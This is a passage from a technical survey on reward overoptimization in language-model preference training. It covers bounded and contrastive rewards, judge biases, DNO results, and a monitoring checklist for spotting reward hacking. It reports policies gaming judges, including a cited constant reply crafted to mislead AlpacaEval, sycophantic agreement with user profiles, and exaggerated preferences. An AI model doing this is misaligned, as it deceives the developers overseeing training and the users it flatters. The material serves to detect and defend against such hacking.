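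The protection weakens quickly as the KL penalty shrinks. At β = 0.02, the factor is e^25, and the policy almost always produces the flawed response. The bound also does little against small errors. If a bias toward longer responses adds 2 points, the raw reward multiplies the odds by 7.4 and the bounded one by 4.6. A bounded reward therefore protects much better against rare, very large errors than against the common, modest biases that judges are known to have.

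Standard GRPO can remove even this protection. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if one response scores higher than the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is the same however large its lead.

Contrastive rewards, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also use reference responses but are unbounded. They subtract the average reward of responses sampled in advance for the same prompt. That average is an ordinary baseline, so it can reduce noise but doesn't stop the optimal policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward. With a group baseline, the subtracted average cancels out.

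### How policies can exploit a judge

Bounding the reward doesn't help if a worthless response can win almost every comparison. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which a program answered every request with the same reply, crafted to mislead the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. This shows that a response can get close to the maximum win rate without any useful content, though it doesn't show that ordinary training would discover such a reply.

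Comparing responses within a group wouldn't correct reward hacking once it had spread. If one sample in a group contains a trick that exploits the reward model, that sample wins and the trick becomes more common. Once every sample contains the trick, the samples win half their comparisons on average, and the comparisons no longer train the policy to stop using it.

Ordinary biases are more likely to matter in practice. In the independent test of DNO, GPT-4o's own answer always appeared last in the list of responses it rated, so any position bias would have consistently helped or hurt the teacher. The ratings also didn't correct for length, and by the third round Mistral's sampled responses were about twice as long as the teacher's (2,951 characters against 1,446).

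A judge may also favor policies that learned from a related model. Tsai and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Li and colleagues measured this effect with a "preference leakage" score. The score averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data belonged to the same family. These figures can't be subtracted from the DNO results because they come from different models and data, but they make it more plausible that part of DNO's gain came from resembling GPT-4o.

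Whether a model appears to improve can depend on which opponent it is compared with. Between the second and third rounds of DNO, Mistral's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o kept rising. Against an older GPT-4 model, it fell from 38.7% to 38.2%, and the raw win rate fell from 40.2% to 37.9%. These small declines come from single runs and could be noise, but a developer who tracked only the win rate against GPT-4o would have seen steady progress.

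### Overoptimizing for one user

A user-conditioned reward creates new opportunities for reward hacking because the policy receives information about the user it is trained to please. It could flatter users by agreeing with opinions in their profiles. Hahami and colleagues list such sycophancy among the documented forms of reward hacking. Users' ratings of the responses won't reveal the problem if they enjoy the agreement, but a separate test of factual accuracy would.

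The policy could also exaggerate the preferences in a user's profile. Suppose a user prefers 150-word answers to 200-word ones. A reward that is linear in length would rate a five-word answer higher still, although nobody asked the user about answers that short. Swapping contexts between users doesn't detect this, and may even make the policy look better, because an exaggerated response suits other users especially badly.

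Reward errors are largest for users with little data. Suppose we use best-of-16 sampling, true quality and reward errors are both normally distributed, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| User | Standard deviation of reward error | Gain according to the reward model | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Rare | 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

By the reward model's scores, the rare user benefits twice as much as the common one, but the rare user actually benefits less than half as much. A developer whose dashboard shows only training rewards would misjudge which group benefits more.

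Little of this has been measured directly. Neither Poddar and colleagues nor Kim and Kim reported training a language model against their rewards, and Shenfeld and colleagues didn't vary the amount of optimization. The closest observation comes from Wan and colleagues. When training rewarded a classifier's certainty about students, their teacher model steered the students toward one learning style. The model clearly exploited a personalization bonus, but that bonus wasn't a reward model fitted to users' preferences.

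### Where the gold-reward test is missing

Of the non-scalar rewards in the table below, only ensembles have been compared with scalar PPO in a test that measures both a stronger evaluator's scores and KL distance.

| Reward | Closest test against a scalar reward | Closest test against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a cautious rule | Gold or larger reward model plotted against KL, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues | None |
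| Quantile reward model | Mean against risk-aware utility, scored by the training reward model, Dorka | None |
| CVaR over sampled responses | Test reward and perplexity, Chaudhary and colleagues | None |
| User-conditioned | Accuracy of the reward model, Poddar and colleagues | None |
| Win probability against an anchor | Benchmarks after training, Xu and colleagues | Benchmarks after training, Wang and colleagues |
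| Wins within a group | Benchmarks after training, Wang and colleagues | Benchmarks after training, Wang and colleagues |
| Moving opponent | Final policies compared by one judge, Munos and colleagues | Benchmark after each of three rounds, Wu and colleagues |

A benchmark score after training can show that one policy is better than another, but not whether either had already passed its peak. For pairwise rewards, the missing experiment is fairly simple. A pairwise gold model could label data for a scalar proxy and a pairwise proxy of the same size. Training a policy against each proxy and measuring its win rate against a fixed set of opponents throughout would show which proxy's policy peaks later and higher.

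### A monitoring checklist

In a real project there is no gold model, so the developer has to combine several imperfect signals.

| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge | Use a model from another family that didn't learn from the same preference data | Its score stalls while the training reward rises |
| Several opponents | Compare with the starting model, a recent checkpoint and an outside model | Win rates move in different directions |
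| Worst responses | Average the second judge's scores for the worst 10% of samples | This average falls while the overall one rises |
| Individual users | Track the gain over the reference policy for each group, using people's own ratings where possible | A group's training reward rises but its ratings don't |
| Length and format | Record average length, very long responses and the share with lists | Values move far outside the range in the preference data |
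| KL distance | Measure it from the original model, even if the reference changes each round | It keeps growing without gains from the second judge |

The second judge needs independent training data as well as independent parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they judged with PaLM 2 than when they used their larger reward model, which had learned from the same preferences as the training rewards. The developer should show the judge each pair in both orders and also read a sample of responses, because someone has to notice a new way of exploiting the reward before anyone can measure how often it occurs.

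The developer should choose a stopping rule before training starts. For example, they could stop when the second judge's score stays more than two standard errors below its best value for two evaluations in a row, then return to the best checkpoint. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point drop isn't a reason to stop. Evaluation should start early, because DPO models can peak within a quarter of an epoch.

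Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favors those that scored well by chance. The final evaluation therefore needs new prompts and, ideally, human raters or a third judge that was not used to choose the checkpoint.
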